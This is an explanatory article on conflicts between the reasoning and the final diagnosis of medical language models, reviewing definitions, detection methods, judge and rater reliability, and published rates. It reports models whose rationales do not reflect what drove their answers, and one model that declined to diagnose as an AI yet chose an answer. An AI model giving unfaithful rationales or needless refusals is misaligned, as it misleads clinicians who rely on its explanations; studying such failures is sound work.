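# Mismatch between stated rationale and selected diagnosis in medical language models

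## What counts as a mismatch between rationale and diagnosis?

A medical language model's reply to a patient description usually contains some reasoning and a diagnosis. The two can conflict, as when the reasoning supports a blood clot in the lung but the final answer is pneumonia. This mismatch matters because readers often rely on different parts of the reply, and someone who relies on one part may miss what the other contains.

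Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Many current systems first write a *reasoning trace*, in which they work through the case, and then give the answer. The trace is therefore part of the input for the answer and can shape it, but nothing in the procedure forces the answer to follow from it. Other systems answer first and explain afterwards. A *rationale* is any text that a model offers in support of its diagnosis, whether it comes before or after the diagnosis.

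The order of fields in a model's output is a poor guide to the purpose of its rationale. A prompt in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026) asks the model for a JSON object, a set of labeled fields that a program can read. The reasoning field comes before the diagnosis field, which suggests that the model should reason first and then decide. But the instructions tell it to justify why "the selected diagnosis fits best", as if it had already chosen one.

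That prompt requires the exact name of a disease from a fixed list. Others require an option letter, as on a licensing exam. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026), for example, pairs a reasoning field with an answer field that holds A, B, C or D. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models for step-by-step reasoning, a short list of key factors, a single letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Free text is also common. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options from ten US licensing-exam questions and asked for the most likely diagnosis plus a differential, the list of other conditions that could explain the findings.

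Benchmarks mostly score only the answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested a model on maternal and child health cases and had a second language model grade its diagnoses. The grader received the model's diagnosis and the correct one, but not the reasoning trace. A clinician deciding whether to trust a suggestion will read the rationale, while software that files the result in a patient's record would take the structured field, which it can parse.

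### One patient, four diagnoses

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless four days after a knee replacement, with sharp chest pain that worsens as she breathes in. She has no fever, her pulse is 115 and her chest X-ray is clear. The model must choose among A, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung); B, pneumonia; C, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung); and D, myocardial infarction. Its trace lists the recent surgery and immobility, which favor clots, and the clear X-ray, which counts against pneumonia and pneumothorax. The trace gives pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis, but the answer field contains B, pneumonia.

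The *stated diagnosis* is the one the rationale names as its conclusion (here, pulmonary embolism). The *implied diagnosis* is the one the rationale's content best supports, whether or not the model names it (also pulmonary embolism). The *selected diagnosis* is the model's answer (pneumonia). The *reference diagnosis* is the one graders take as correct (pulmonary embolism, if a CT scan has confirmed it). A *mismatch* exists when the selected diagnosis differs from the stated or the implied one, regardless of whether it agrees with the reference diagnosis.

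The mismatch in the example is explicit because the stated diagnosis differs from the selected one. Anyone can see it by comparing the two names, even without medical training.

In a variant of this example, the trace covers the same findings (the surgery, the clear film and the absence of fever) but ends by calling pneumonia the best fit. The answer field again holds B. The stated and selected diagnoses now match, so comparing their names reveals no problem, although the findings still point to an embolism. This is an implicit mismatch, and noticing it takes medical knowledge. In *MedAD-R1*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the implied answer by hiding the model's own choice from the judges. The judges, also language models, see the question, the options and the reasoning, and infer which option the reasoning supports.

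### Three types of inconsistency, from a law exam

*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models to keep their reasoning and answers consistent, sorts inconsistent answers to multiple-choice questions into three types.

They call the first over-exclusion, in which the model rejects every option in its reasoning and then selects one anyway. With the invented patient, it might dismiss pneumothorax and pneumonia because the film is clear, embolism because her calves are not swollen, and infarction because her ECG is normal, and then return B. The reasoning contains no diagnosis to compare with the answer, but the two still conflict because the model selected an option it had ruled out.

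In over-selection, the model accepts several options but answers with only some of them. For example, the trace might list both embolism and pneumonia as plausible and include no reason to drop either, yet the model answers only B. The remaining type is the dissociated answer, as in the original example, where the model concludes in its reasoning that the diagnosis is embolism but answers pneumonia. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a severe breakdown between the reasoning and the step that produces the answer.

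The paper tracks the three types only on JEC-QA, a Chinese legal examination set in which a question can have several correct options. The language model DeepSeek-V3 assigned the types. The model under study was trained with an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning. As training went on, over-selection and dissociated answers rose sharply, while over-exclusion rose only a little. For MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the paper gives only overall rates of consistency, so it does not show which type is most common in medicine.

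The legal origin matters most for over-selection. Where the correct answer may be "A and C", a model that endorses both but submits only A has contradicted itself. But if a medical question has a single best answer, a good clinician can find both embolism and pneumonia plausible and still pick one. A model that does the same has committed a mismatch only if its own argument favored the other diagnosis. If it gave no grounds for its choice, the rationale has a gap, which is a less serious fault than a mismatch.

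One medical case in the paper fits none of the types neatly. A 33-year-old man has fever, a pustular rash and a hot, painful knee, and the question asks for the right treatment. The reasoning from both the untrained model and the model trained for consistency concludes with ceftriaxone plus azithromycin, which is not among the five options. Both models then answer B, cefixime and azithromycin. Since B is the answer in the key, a grader that checks only the letter would mark both responses as correct. The same thing can happen in diagnosis when a model's reasoning leads to a disease that is not among the options and the model still has to choose a letter.

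### Boundary cases

Different names for the same disease are not a mismatch. A rationale that supports "PE" agrees with a selected diagnosis of "pulmonary embolism", but a program that compares spelling will flag the pair. The grader that Adewuyi and colleagues used to check diagnoses against the reference accepted varicella for chicken pox and GBS for Guillain-Barré syndrome. The comparison between rationale and diagnosis also needs to accept synonyms and abbreviations.

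Answers that drop a qualifier are harder to classify. In one of their cases, the model's trace gave the most likely diagnosis as postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy (heavy bleeding after birth because the blood does not clot properly), but the final answer was only "postpartum hemorrhage". The grader accepted the full version and rejected the short one. A sensible test is whether the missing words would change what a clinician does next. A bleeding patient whose blood does not clot needs different treatment from one whose uterus has failed to contract, so this omission counts as a mismatch. For the invented patient, dropping "right-sided" from "right-sided pulmonary embolism" would make little difference to what the clinician does, whereas dropping "massive" would be a serious omission.

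Suppose a model returns a ranked differential with pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second, while nearly everything it writes favors embolism. The top-ranked diagnosis counts as the selected one, so this is an implicit mismatch. If embolism is correct, this answer would get one point out of two under the scoring in the study by Gjunkshi and colleagues, because the correct diagnosis is in the differential but not ranked first. That score reflects the poor prioritization, but it cannot show whether the model's own argument supported its ranking.

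A model's ranking of diagnoses can reflect danger as well as probability. The prompt for *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, includes instructions to rank the differential by probability and note red flags, and later to prioritize safety in its decision. A model given such instructions could reasonably rate pneumonia as more likely and still put embolism first because it is more dangerous to miss. Whether that is a mismatch depends on whether the model was asked for the most likely diagnosis or the one to rule out first.

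A diagnosis mentioned only tentatively in the trace does not count as the stated diagnosis. Raising pneumonia, noting that the chest X-ray is clear, and then dropping pneumonia is how a differential diagnosis is meant to work. To exclude such candidates, Adewuyi and colleagues wrote extraction rules that look for phrases of commitment ("let's go with", "the most likely diagnosis is"), skip any candidate directly before a question mark, and take the last one that remains.

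Rules of this kind don't work for some traces. In one of their cases, a two-day-old baby passed stool late, after mild interventions, and is feeding well. The reference diagnosis is meconium plug syndrome, a temporary blockage. The model writes that this fits the history better than Hirschsprung disease, a defect in the nerves of the bowel. It then alternates between the two until it runs out of space, and when the test program prompts it for an answer, it gives Hirschsprung disease. The best argument in the trace supports meconium plug syndrome, but the last diagnosis the model commits to in the trace could be either one, depending on where the text happened to stop.

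Traces that never reach a conclusion are common enough to need their own category. After its final round of training, the MamaReason model failed to supply an accepted answer on its first attempt in 94 of 434 cases, nearly always because it was still reasoning when it reached the 3,000-token limit. The extraction rules found an explicit commitment to a diagnosis in 75 of those 94 traces. These commitments can be compared with the eventual answers, though a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong. In one case, the trace had settled on juvenile idiopathic arthritis, but the later answer was osteosarcoma, which the grader accepted. The other 19 traces may still imply a diagnosis. If a trace does not, the case should be recorded as "undetermined", because counting it as agreement would overstate the model's consistency, and counting it as a mismatch would imply that the model contradicted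 a conclusion it never reached.

The same goes for a rationale that supports nothing. In a user study, *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most human analysts had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and could not back the diagnosis with evidence. An unsupported diagnosis is a different problem from a rationale that supports another disease.

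Clinicians can disagree about what counts as a mismatch. Two clinicians reviewed 35 selected MamaReason cases, most of which the automatic grader had marked wrong, and judged whether the model's reasoning was consistent with its answer in each. One flagged nine cases as inconsistent, and the other flagged only one, which was not among the nine. There are too few cases to tell us much about how often the model contradicts itself, but the disagreement suggests that reviewers need agreed rules for synonyms, qualifiers and unfinished traces before they can judge consistency reliably.

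### Agreement, correctness and faithfulness

Whether the rationale and diagnosis agree is separate from whether the diagnosis is correct, and from *faithfulness*, the degree to which the rationale reports what influenced the selected diagnosis. The invented patient, whose reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, shows how these three can vary independently.

| What the model does | Agreement | Correct selection | Faithful rationale |
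|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for embolism from the surgery and the clear film, selects embolism, and those findings drove the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argues the same way and selects embolism, but only because a nurse's note reads "?PE", which the rationale never mentions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misreads the film as showing pneumonia, argues from that, and selects pneumonia for that reason | Yes | No | Yes |
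| Argues for pneumonia, selects embolism, and gives no reason for the switch | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for embolism, selects pneumonia, and gives no reason for the switch | No | No | No |
| Writes that the findings favor embolism but that it will defer to a senior doctor's note, and selects pneumonia because of the note | No | No | Yes |

The last row may look odd because the model lists findings that support one disease but selects another. However, its output also includes the factor that decided the choice, so a reader knows what to check.

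Model outputs include all four combinations of correctness and consistency between rationale and answer. In Lin and colleagues' results on the legal exam, a model trained with an outcome-only reward gave 951 responses that were correct and consistent, 285 that were correct but inconsistent, 513 that were wrong but consistent, and 365 that were wrong and inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the rationale is factually accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding consistency alone can favor coherent explanations that describe findings absent from the image.

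A correct diagnosis can also come with an unfaithful rationale, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Bolla and colleagues removed the clinical concepts that models had cited, one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, even though most of the answers were correct. The test is rough because a well-supported diagnosis can stay the same when one finding is removed.

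Separate properties can still be correlated. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning correlated at 0.85 across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and the two scores never differed by three points or more. These results don't rule out superficial pattern matching, although the paper concludes that they do. The reasoning score measures correctness, because it rewards closeness to an expert panel's reasoning. A model that picked its answer first and then wrote the textbook justification would score just as well.

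## How is a mismatch detected?

A program can easily read the selected diagnosis because it is in a labeled field or on a final line. The rationale is harder to process because the stated diagnosis may be anywhere in several thousand tokens of free text, and the implied diagnosis may not appear by name. Researchers use text rules to find the stated diagnosis and use judge models to infer the implied one. If the rationale contains labels or numbers, a program can check them directly against the answer.

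### Extracting the stated diagnosis by rule

The extractor that Adewuyi and colleagues wrote for MamaReason's unfinished traces uses only text patterns, with no model involved. It works as follows:

1. Find every cue phrase. The cues are "let's" followed by words such as "go with" or "settle on"; "I'll" or "I will" followed by similar words; phrases such as "the most likely diagnosis is" or "working diagnosis:"; phrases such as "my final answer is"; and the key that opens the prediction field of a JSON object.
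2. Capture up to 160 characters after the cue, stopping at the end of the sentence or line. Cut the capture at "because", "since", "given that" or "for the final answer", so that the model's reasons do not become part of the disease name.
3. Discard captures that are unlikely to be a diagnosis, such as those that begin with "this", "still" or "the same", and those that contain placeholder text from the prompt. Also discard any capture that runs into a question mark or the end of the saved text.
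4. Keep the last capture that remains, or abstain if there are none.

Suppose the trace for the invented patient with the knee replacement includes "Let's go with pneumonia?" and later "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism because she had surgery four days ago." The extractor skips the question and returns "pulmonary embolism".

Using the last diagnosis a trace commits to matters because models sometimes change their diagnosis partway through. Adewuyi and colleagues also tried stopping at the point where a trace had committed to the same diagnosis twice. In MamaReason's final version, 91 of 434 traces reached that point, and the diagnosis there matched the model's eventual answer in 84. In the other seven, a detector that stopped early could have reported a mismatch when the model had only changed its diagnosis later in the trace.

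The rules depend on the phrasing of the model they were written for. Adewuyi and colleagues developed them on traces from the final version of MamaReason, then applied them unchanged to an earlier version. Of the 75 captures from the earlier version, four were not diagnoses: "something like", "the cause of the bleeding", "often the one that explains all the symptoms" and a fragment about indoor air pollution. Another named two diseases, "endometrial cancer or endometrial hyperplasia". One began "Global Developmental Delay as it's a widely recognized term", because "as it's" is not among the phrases that end a capture. If a model wrote "This is a pulmonary embolism", the extractor would find no cue and abstain. Anyone who applies such rules to a new model should first read a sample of the captures.

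Abstentions also affect the reported match rate. In the final version, the extracted diagnosis matched the eventual answer in 67 traces, which is 89% of the 75 traces with an extracted diagnosis but 71% of all 94 unfinished traces. Readers need the number of abstentions to interpret either percentage.

### Matching the names

Once the program has two names, it must check whether they mean the same thing. Adewuyi and colleagues convert both to lower case, replace everything except letters and digits with spaces, and require an exact match. This takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but small spelling differences prevent a match. For example, "Hirschsprung's disease" becomes "hirschsprung s disease", which does not match "hirschsprung disease". Exact matching therefore tends to understate agreement, though it rarely treats two different diseases as one.

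A judge model can check the pairs that fail the exact match. The grader in the same study accepted "Global Developmental Delay" for "Mental retardation" but rejected "a benign ovarian cyst" where the reference was a benign ovarian tumor. To look for mismatches, one could give such a grader the stated diagnosis in place of the reference.

The order of the two names would then matter. The grader requires clinically important qualifiers from the reference but accepts extra detail in the prediction. For example, it accepted "genital tract trauma causing postpartum hemorrhage" for "Genital Tract Trauma". With the stated diagnosis as the reference, it should detect when the answer drops an important qualifier but may miss one that the answer adds. Running the comparison in both directions would cover both cases.

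The grader was also not fully consistent, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. It gave different verdicts on identical predictions from the two versions of MamaReason in six cases when they answered without a reasoning trace, and in five more when they reasoned first.

### Inferring the implied diagnosis

*Back-inference* tests for an implicit mismatch, which rules that extract a diagnosis name cannot detect. A judge infers the diagnosis from the rationale without seeing the model's answer.

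Zhang and colleagues describe a protocol in the supplement to *MedAD-R1*. A filter first removes explicit restatements of the final option from the reasoning trace, because a judge could otherwise copy them. Three judge models from different families (GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) then each receive the question, the options and the remaining text, but not the medical image. The judges are instructed to rely only on the reasoning, to ignore any final option the filter missed, and not to use outside medical knowledge to work out which option is correct.

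Each judge returns an option letter, or INSUFFICIENT if the reasoning is too vague or contradictory to support a single option. An option with at least two votes becomes the panel's verdict. If no option has two votes, the verdict is INSUFFICIENT.

For case *i*, let $a_i$ be the selected answer and $\tilde{a}_i$ the panel's verdict. Over *N* cases, the consistency rate is

$$\text{Consistency rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{a}_i = a_i]$$

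where the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. In the implicit version of the invented case, the filter removes the sentence that names pneumonia. The judges then read about the surgery, the immobility and the clear X-ray, and should return C, pulmonary embolism. The model selected B, so the case contributes 0.

An INSUFFICIENT verdict also contributes 0, so a low consistency rate can result either from contradictions or from outputs from which the panel could not infer an option. LLaVA-Med, a medical image model, had a consistency rate of 31.5%, mainly because the panel returned INSUFFICIENT for 66.3% of its outputs. The panel inferred a different option from the selected one in only 2.2%. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, had a consistency rate of 92.2%, with almost no INSUFFICIENT verdicts and contradictions in 7.4% of outputs. Among outputs from which the panel could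 infer an option, the contradiction rates were similar, at 6.5% for LLaVA-Med and 7.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

LLaVA-Med's main problem was therefore reasoning that supported no option, which the consistency rate alone would not show. Studies should report contradictions and INSUFFICIENT verdicts separately. It would also help to separate reasoning the judges found too vague from reasoning they could not agree on, since the panel's rule gives both the same label.

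Hiding the image made a large difference. In another evaluation, the same three judges saw the image and the model's answer, and rated whether the reasoning supported that answer. They found support in 52% of outputs from MiMo-VL-7B, another general model. In back-inference, with the image hidden, they had inferred the option it selected in 95%. For every model compared, the support score was within three points of the score for whether the findings described were visible in the image. Judges who could see the image seem to have marked reasoning down for false findings, even when those findings would have supported the answer if true, so the support score partly measured correctness.

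Written cases need a different form of blinding, in which the judge sees the options and the rationale but not the case description. In *MedAD-R1*, hiding the image removes the evidence because the questions are short, such as which part of the body an image shows. In a written case, the question contains the patient's history. A capable judge could diagnose the patient from that history and report its own diagnosis as the one the rationale supports. A wrong answer would then look like a mismatch even if the rationale clearly argued for it.

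Even this doesn't fully solve the problem, because rationales usually repeat the main findings. One control is to give the judge a version of the rationale with the argument removed and only the findings left. If the judge still picks the same option, it may be relying more on its own medical knowledge than on the model's reasoning.

In a long trace, a judge might also give too much weight to a lengthy argument for a diagnosis that is rejected later in a single sentence. The judge's instructions should state that a later rejection overrides an earlier argument.

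### Checking labels and numbers

Some rationales have enough structure for a program to check them without a judge. In *HERO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a chest X-ray in free text and then mark 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, in a JSON object. For each label, their program searches the text for a matching disease term, then checks the same clause for words that signal negation or uncertainty, such as "no", "without" or "cannot exclude". If it finds one, the mention does not count as support for a positive label. For example, if the text reads "no sign of pneumonia" but the pneumonia label is positive, the program has found a contradiction.

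The clause rule can give wrong results. Applied literally, it would treat "right lower lobe pneumonia without effusion" as a denial of pneumonia, because "without" is in the same clause as "pneumonia".

Uncertain findings are even harder to check, and Zhao and colleagues treat them in two ways. During training, the program counts "cannot exclude pneumonia" as no support for a positive label. In the final evaluation, one of their metrics counts an uncertain mention as support. The same output could be a mismatch under the first definition and consistent under the second, so researchers who use this kind of check should state how they treat uncertainty.

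That metric, the unsupported diagnosis rate, is the share of positive labels that have no support in the text:

$$\text{Unsupported diagnosis rate} = \frac{\text{positive labels with no supporting mention}}{\text{all positive labels}}$$

This metric combines findings that the text denies with findings that it never mentions, much as the consistency rate combines contradictions with INSUFFICIENT verdicts. It also counts mismatches in only one direction, so it misses cases where the text describes pneumonia but the label is negative. Zhao and colleagues therefore report a self-consistency score, which compares the labels implied by the text with those in the answer and penalizes differences in either direction. They also report a "rationale faithfulness score", but it uses the reference labels, so it mixes agreement with correctness and does not show what influenced the answer.

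To calculate the self-consistency score, the researchers use a program called CheXbert to extract labels from the text. CheXbert also produced the answer labels on which they trained the model, so a high score may partly show that the model has learned to label text as CheXbert does, including its errors. Models without that training could score lower because they follow different labeling conventions. Checking a sample with another labeling program, or with radiologists, would help to distinguish self-consistency from agreement with CheXbert.

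A rationale that includes numbers allows a more exact check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See, Measure, and Reason*, introduce PathoVernier, a set of 759 questions about microscope images of tissue. The answers depend on cell counts, such as which region has the highest density of a given cell type. The researchers also train a model to report its counts before it answers, and a program applies the question's decision rule to those counts. If a model reports 40 lymphocytes in the left region and 25 in a right region of the same size, but answers that the right region is denser, the program finds the contradiction without any medical judgment.

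Patho-R1, a model trained for pathology, chose the correct category on a question about the ratio of two cell types, but its own cell counts gave a ratio in a different category. The counts were also wrong.

This kind of check tests only whether the answer follows from the model's own counts, so a response with wrong counts passes if its answer matches them. The check also needs counts that a program can read. When the program cannot derive a result from the counts or the answer, Zhang and colleagues score the response 0 for consistency, the same as a contradiction. Responses without usable measurements seem to be common in some models. Zhang and colleagues leave out one of their measurement-based scores for four medical and pathology models because that score covered less than 30% of the models' responses.

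Some ordinary diagnostic reasoning can be checked in a similar way. The Wells score, for example, adds up points for features that suggest pulmonary embolism, and a common version treats embolism as likely above 4 points. The invented patient would get 1.5 points for recent surgery, 1.5 for a fast pulse and 3 if embolism is the leading diagnosis, for a total of 6. A program could flag a trace that contains this total followed by the conclusion that the score makes embolism unlikely. Most diagnostic arguments contain few such calculations, so judges or people have to assess the rest.

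### How reliable are the judges?

Zhang and colleagues report how often the three judges in *MedAD-R1* agreed with one another, but not how often they were right. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, all three gave the same verdict on 857, only two agreed on 127, and all three differed on 16. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

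Judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Any two of the three disagreed on about 10% of outputs, roughly what one would expect if each were wrong on 5%. If those errors were independent, two or more judges would be wrong about the same output less than 1% of the time. Yet all three gave different verdicts on 1.6% of outputs, and at least two must have been wrong each time if only one verdict was correct. This suggests that the judges tend to make errors on the same outputs, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

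The agreement sample also seems to differ from the main evaluation. About 20% of the individual verdicts in the sample were INSUFFICIENT. The sampled outputs came from four models partway through training, but on the test set the panel returned INSUFFICIENT for less than 0.3% of outputs from models at the same stage. Similar outputs seem unlikely to produce such different rates, so the kappa of 0.87 may not apply to the main results.

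Fewer than 1% of the questions in the dataset ask for a specific disease or its grade. Most ask for the body part, the type of scan, or whether anything is abnormal. Judges able to tell that a passage describes a retina may be less reliable at deciding whether a long argument favors embolism or pneumonia. One of the judges, GLM-4.6V-Flash, was also one of the models evaluated, so it helped judge its own outputs, although the protocol hid the model's identity.

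The paper compares human ratings with those of a different judge, MedGemma-4B, which scored outputs during training. The two agreed on 96.3% of ratings in a held-out set of 1,000 outputs. This figure doesn't measure the panel's accuracy, because MedGemma-4B was given the image and the answer and rated five separate qualities.

MedGemma-4B initially agreed with the annotators 84.1% of the time on whether the reasoning supported the answer. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, agreement rose to 96.5%, with no change to the model. A validation result therefore applies to the specific model and prompt tested, and changing either calls for a new test.

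### How reliable are human raters?

Validating a judge requires reliable human ratings. In *MedAD-R1*, two annotators independently reviewed 1,000 of the rationales written for the training and test data. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether a rationale was free of contradictions, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85. The rationales were short, averaging 68 tokens in the training data.

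The researchers had supposedly kept only rationales that passed a check for contradictions. But if the two annotators marked about the same share of rationales as contradictory, their agreement of 94.7% and kappa of 0.85 imply that this share was roughly a quarter. Either the earlier check missed many contradictions, or the published figures do not describe the sample accurately.

The two clinicians who reviewed MamaReason's much longer traces for Adewuyi and colleagues agreed far less. One raised nine flags, and the other raised only one, on a case the first had not flagged.

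They still gave the same rating in 25 of 35 cases, or 71%, which may sound reasonable. But two people who rate 26 and 34 of the 35 cases as consistent would agree on about 73% by chance:

$$\frac{26}{35}\times\frac{34}{35}+\frac{9}{35}\times\frac{1}{35}\approx 0.73$$

Cohen's kappa was −0.054, and the clinicians could see the automatic grader's verdicts as they worked. The sample was too small and selective to show that clinicians are generally unable to recognize mismatches, but these ratings cannot serve as a standard for testing a detector.

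The clinicians' agreement was somewhat higher (kappa = 0.22) when they judged whether the model was overthinking. For that item, they were given a threshold (at least three redundant passes through the diagnosis without new information) and asked for a supporting quotation. A similar rule for mismatches could require reviewers to quote the passage that supports another diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had a third, senior expert settle disagreements, and a validation study for a mismatch detector could do the same.

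### Why rare mismatches produce many false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of mismatches, and 95% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 95% of consistent cases. If 5% of 1,000 cases are mismatches, the detector catches 45 of the 50 mismatches but also wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 consistent cases, so only about half of its flags are correct.

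The result depends heavily on how common mismatches are:

| True mismatch rate | Mismatches in 1,000 cases | Mismatches caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

False alarms also distort the measured rate. In the 5% example, the detector flags about 9.3% of cases, nearly twice the true rate. If we know how accurate the detector is, we can correct for this:

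$$\text{True rate}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.0925-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.05$$

Without the correction, the same detector would give a 5% mismatch rate for a model that never contradicted itself. Most models in *MedAD-R1* had consistency rates between 92% and 97%, so panel errors could account for much of the remaining 3% to 8% and for some of the differences between models. The panel's sensitivity and specificity would show how much, but measuring them requires reliable human labels.

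Estimating a detector's sensitivity takes many labeled cases. A random sample of 100 cases with a 5% mismatch rate would contain about five mismatches, so missing one more would lower the estimated sensitivity by 20 percentage points. At that rate, researchers would need to label about 1,000 cases to find 50 mismatches. They could label fewer by oversampling the cases the detector flags, as long as they also label enough unflagged cases to find the mismatches it misses. They would then need to weight the results to reflect the original population.

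A second check can remove many false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy reviewed the roughly 93 flagged cases, and the two detectors' errors were independent, it would keep about 40 of the 45 real mismatches and only two or three of the false alarms. About 94% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two similar judge models are unlikely to achieve this, because they may misread the same traces. A text rule paired with a judge model, or a judge model paired with a clinician, would probably share fewer errors.

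## How often do rationale and diagnosis disagree?

Published rates of disagreement range from about 2% to more than 60%. Researchers differ on whether to count vague reasoning as disagreement, and one set of figures covers only outputs that a model failed to finish. The rate also varies widely between datasets, even for a single model.

### Questions about medical images

The largest comparison comes from *MedAD-R1*. Zhang and colleagues ran each model five times on 52,025 test questions, and a panel of three judges inferred an answer from the reasoning in each output. The 14 general-purpose models tested without extra training had consistency rates between 92.1% and 97.0%. Of the four medical models, Lingshu-7B reached 95.6%, but the other three scored below 40%.

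These low scores could suggest that some medical models contradict themselves most of the time. The supplement gives a different picture, because it reports how often the panel returned INSUFFICIENT. Subtracting that share and the consistent share from 100% leaves the outputs whose reasoning supported a different option from the selected one:

| Model | Consistent | INSUFFICIENT | Different option | Different option, among outputs where the panel inferred one |
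|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVLM-R1 | 38.9% | 54.9% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 32.5% | 58.9% | 8.6% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | 31.5% | 66.3% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 95.6% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 14 general models | 92.1–97.0% | 0.1–4.5% | 2.6–7.4% | 2.7–7.4% |

Vague or missing reasoning therefore accounts for most of the gap between the three low scorers and the rest. A smaller problem, partly hidden by the vagueness, is that some rationales pointed to a different option from the one the model selected (last column). This happened in about one in five of the HuatuoGPT-Vision rationales that the judges could interpret, roughly three times the rate of the worst general model. MedVLM-R1 also did worse than the general models on this measure, while LLaVA-Med was within their range.

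In one published example, two models selected an answer after writing text that supported neither option. The image is a thyroid ultrasound with a visible abnormal area, and the question asks whether there are any clinically significant findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote that, as an AI, it could not provide a medical diagnosis, advised the user to consult a professional, and then selected "No". LLaVA-Med misidentified the thyroid as a kidney, wrote that it could not tell whether there were significant findings without more clinical context, and also selected "No". Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show other models failing, so it can't be used to estimate how common such refusals are.

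Very short answers may also have added to the INSUFFICIENT verdicts. If the model answers a question about the type of scan with little more than "This is an MRI", the filter that removes restatements of the selected option could leave the judges with almost nothing to assess.

The same three judges, shown the image and the selected answer, also rated whether the reasoning in these outputs contradicted itself or conflicted with that answer. They found no contradiction in more than 97% of outputs from each of the three low scorers, which again suggests that vagueness was the main problem.

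For all 14 general models, this direct question produced lower contradiction rates than back-inference did, ranging from 0.7% to 4.5%. The difference was largest for Qwen3.6-27B, at 1.6% with the direct question and 7.4% with back-inference. This is unexpected, because the direct question also covers contradictions within the reasoning itself. Judges may read the reasoning too charitably when they know the answer, or misread it when they don't. Without human labels for these outputs, we can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

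We can also learn little about diagnosis from these rates. Two of the dataset's five tasks, deciding whether an image is abnormal and locating the lesion, are parts of making a diagnosis, but only 0.8% of the questions ask for the disease or its grade. A model could contradict itself on every one of those questions and still score 99% for consistency, and readers couldn't tell because Zhang and colleagues don't break down the scores by type of question.

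The disease questions were also much harder. Qwen3.6-27B identified the body part correctly 93.8% of the time but the disease only 8.4% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The overall rate can't show whether models contradict themselves more often on questions they so rarely answer correctly.

Accuracy across all questions doesn't predict consistency very well. MiMo-VL-7B answered 57% of questions correctly but had a consistency rate of 94.6%, while Qwen3.6-27B answered 77% correctly and had a rate of 92.2%.

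Results varied somewhat with the source of the images. On five outside datasets, the general models' consistency rates ranged from 88.8% to 96.0%, while those of the three low scorers stayed low, at 28% to 37%. Qwen3.6-27B's contradiction rate rose from 7.4% to 10.8%.

### Unfinished answers to written cases

The MamaReason study provides evidence from written cases, but only for outputs with a particular kind of error. Adewuyi and colleagues used 434 maternal and child health narratives, in 217 pairs of similar patients whose details point to different diagnoses. They tested the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples, and again after reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learned from rewards.

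If the model produced no usable diagnosis in its first 3,000 tokens, the test program closed the trace and asked for a diagnosis. This happened in 93 cases with the SFT version and 94 with the RL version. The text rules found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the unfinished traces from each version. The model then returned a different diagnosis in 17 of those 75 cases with SFT (23%) and 8 of 75 with RL (11%).

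The forced answer usually kept the stated diagnosis. In one case, the trace included "Let's stick with vasa previa" (a condition in which fetal blood vessels lie across the cervix), and the model answered vasa previa. When the diagnosis changed, the result could be better or worse. In the case where the trace had settled on juvenile idiopathic arthritis, the forced answer was osteosarcoma, which was correct. In the case of postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy, the forced answer left out the coagulopathy, and the grader rejected it after accepting the full diagnosis. A count of mismatches would include both changes without showing that the first corrected an error and the second introduced one.

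The figures of 17 and 8 probably overstate how often the model changed its diagnosis, because they come from an exact comparison of names. In four of the 17 SFT mismatches, the captured text was not a diagnosis, such as "something like". Removing them leaves at most 13 changes in 71 traces, or 18%. Several of the remaining captures are or contain abbreviations, such as "GBS" and "Neurofibromatosis Type 2 (NF2)", and may differ from the final answer only in form. The same may be true of "varicella", "GERD" and "AFLP" among the eight RL mismatches.

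The drop from 17 to 8 is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more consistent. The extraction rules were written for the RL version's traces, so they may also work better on them.

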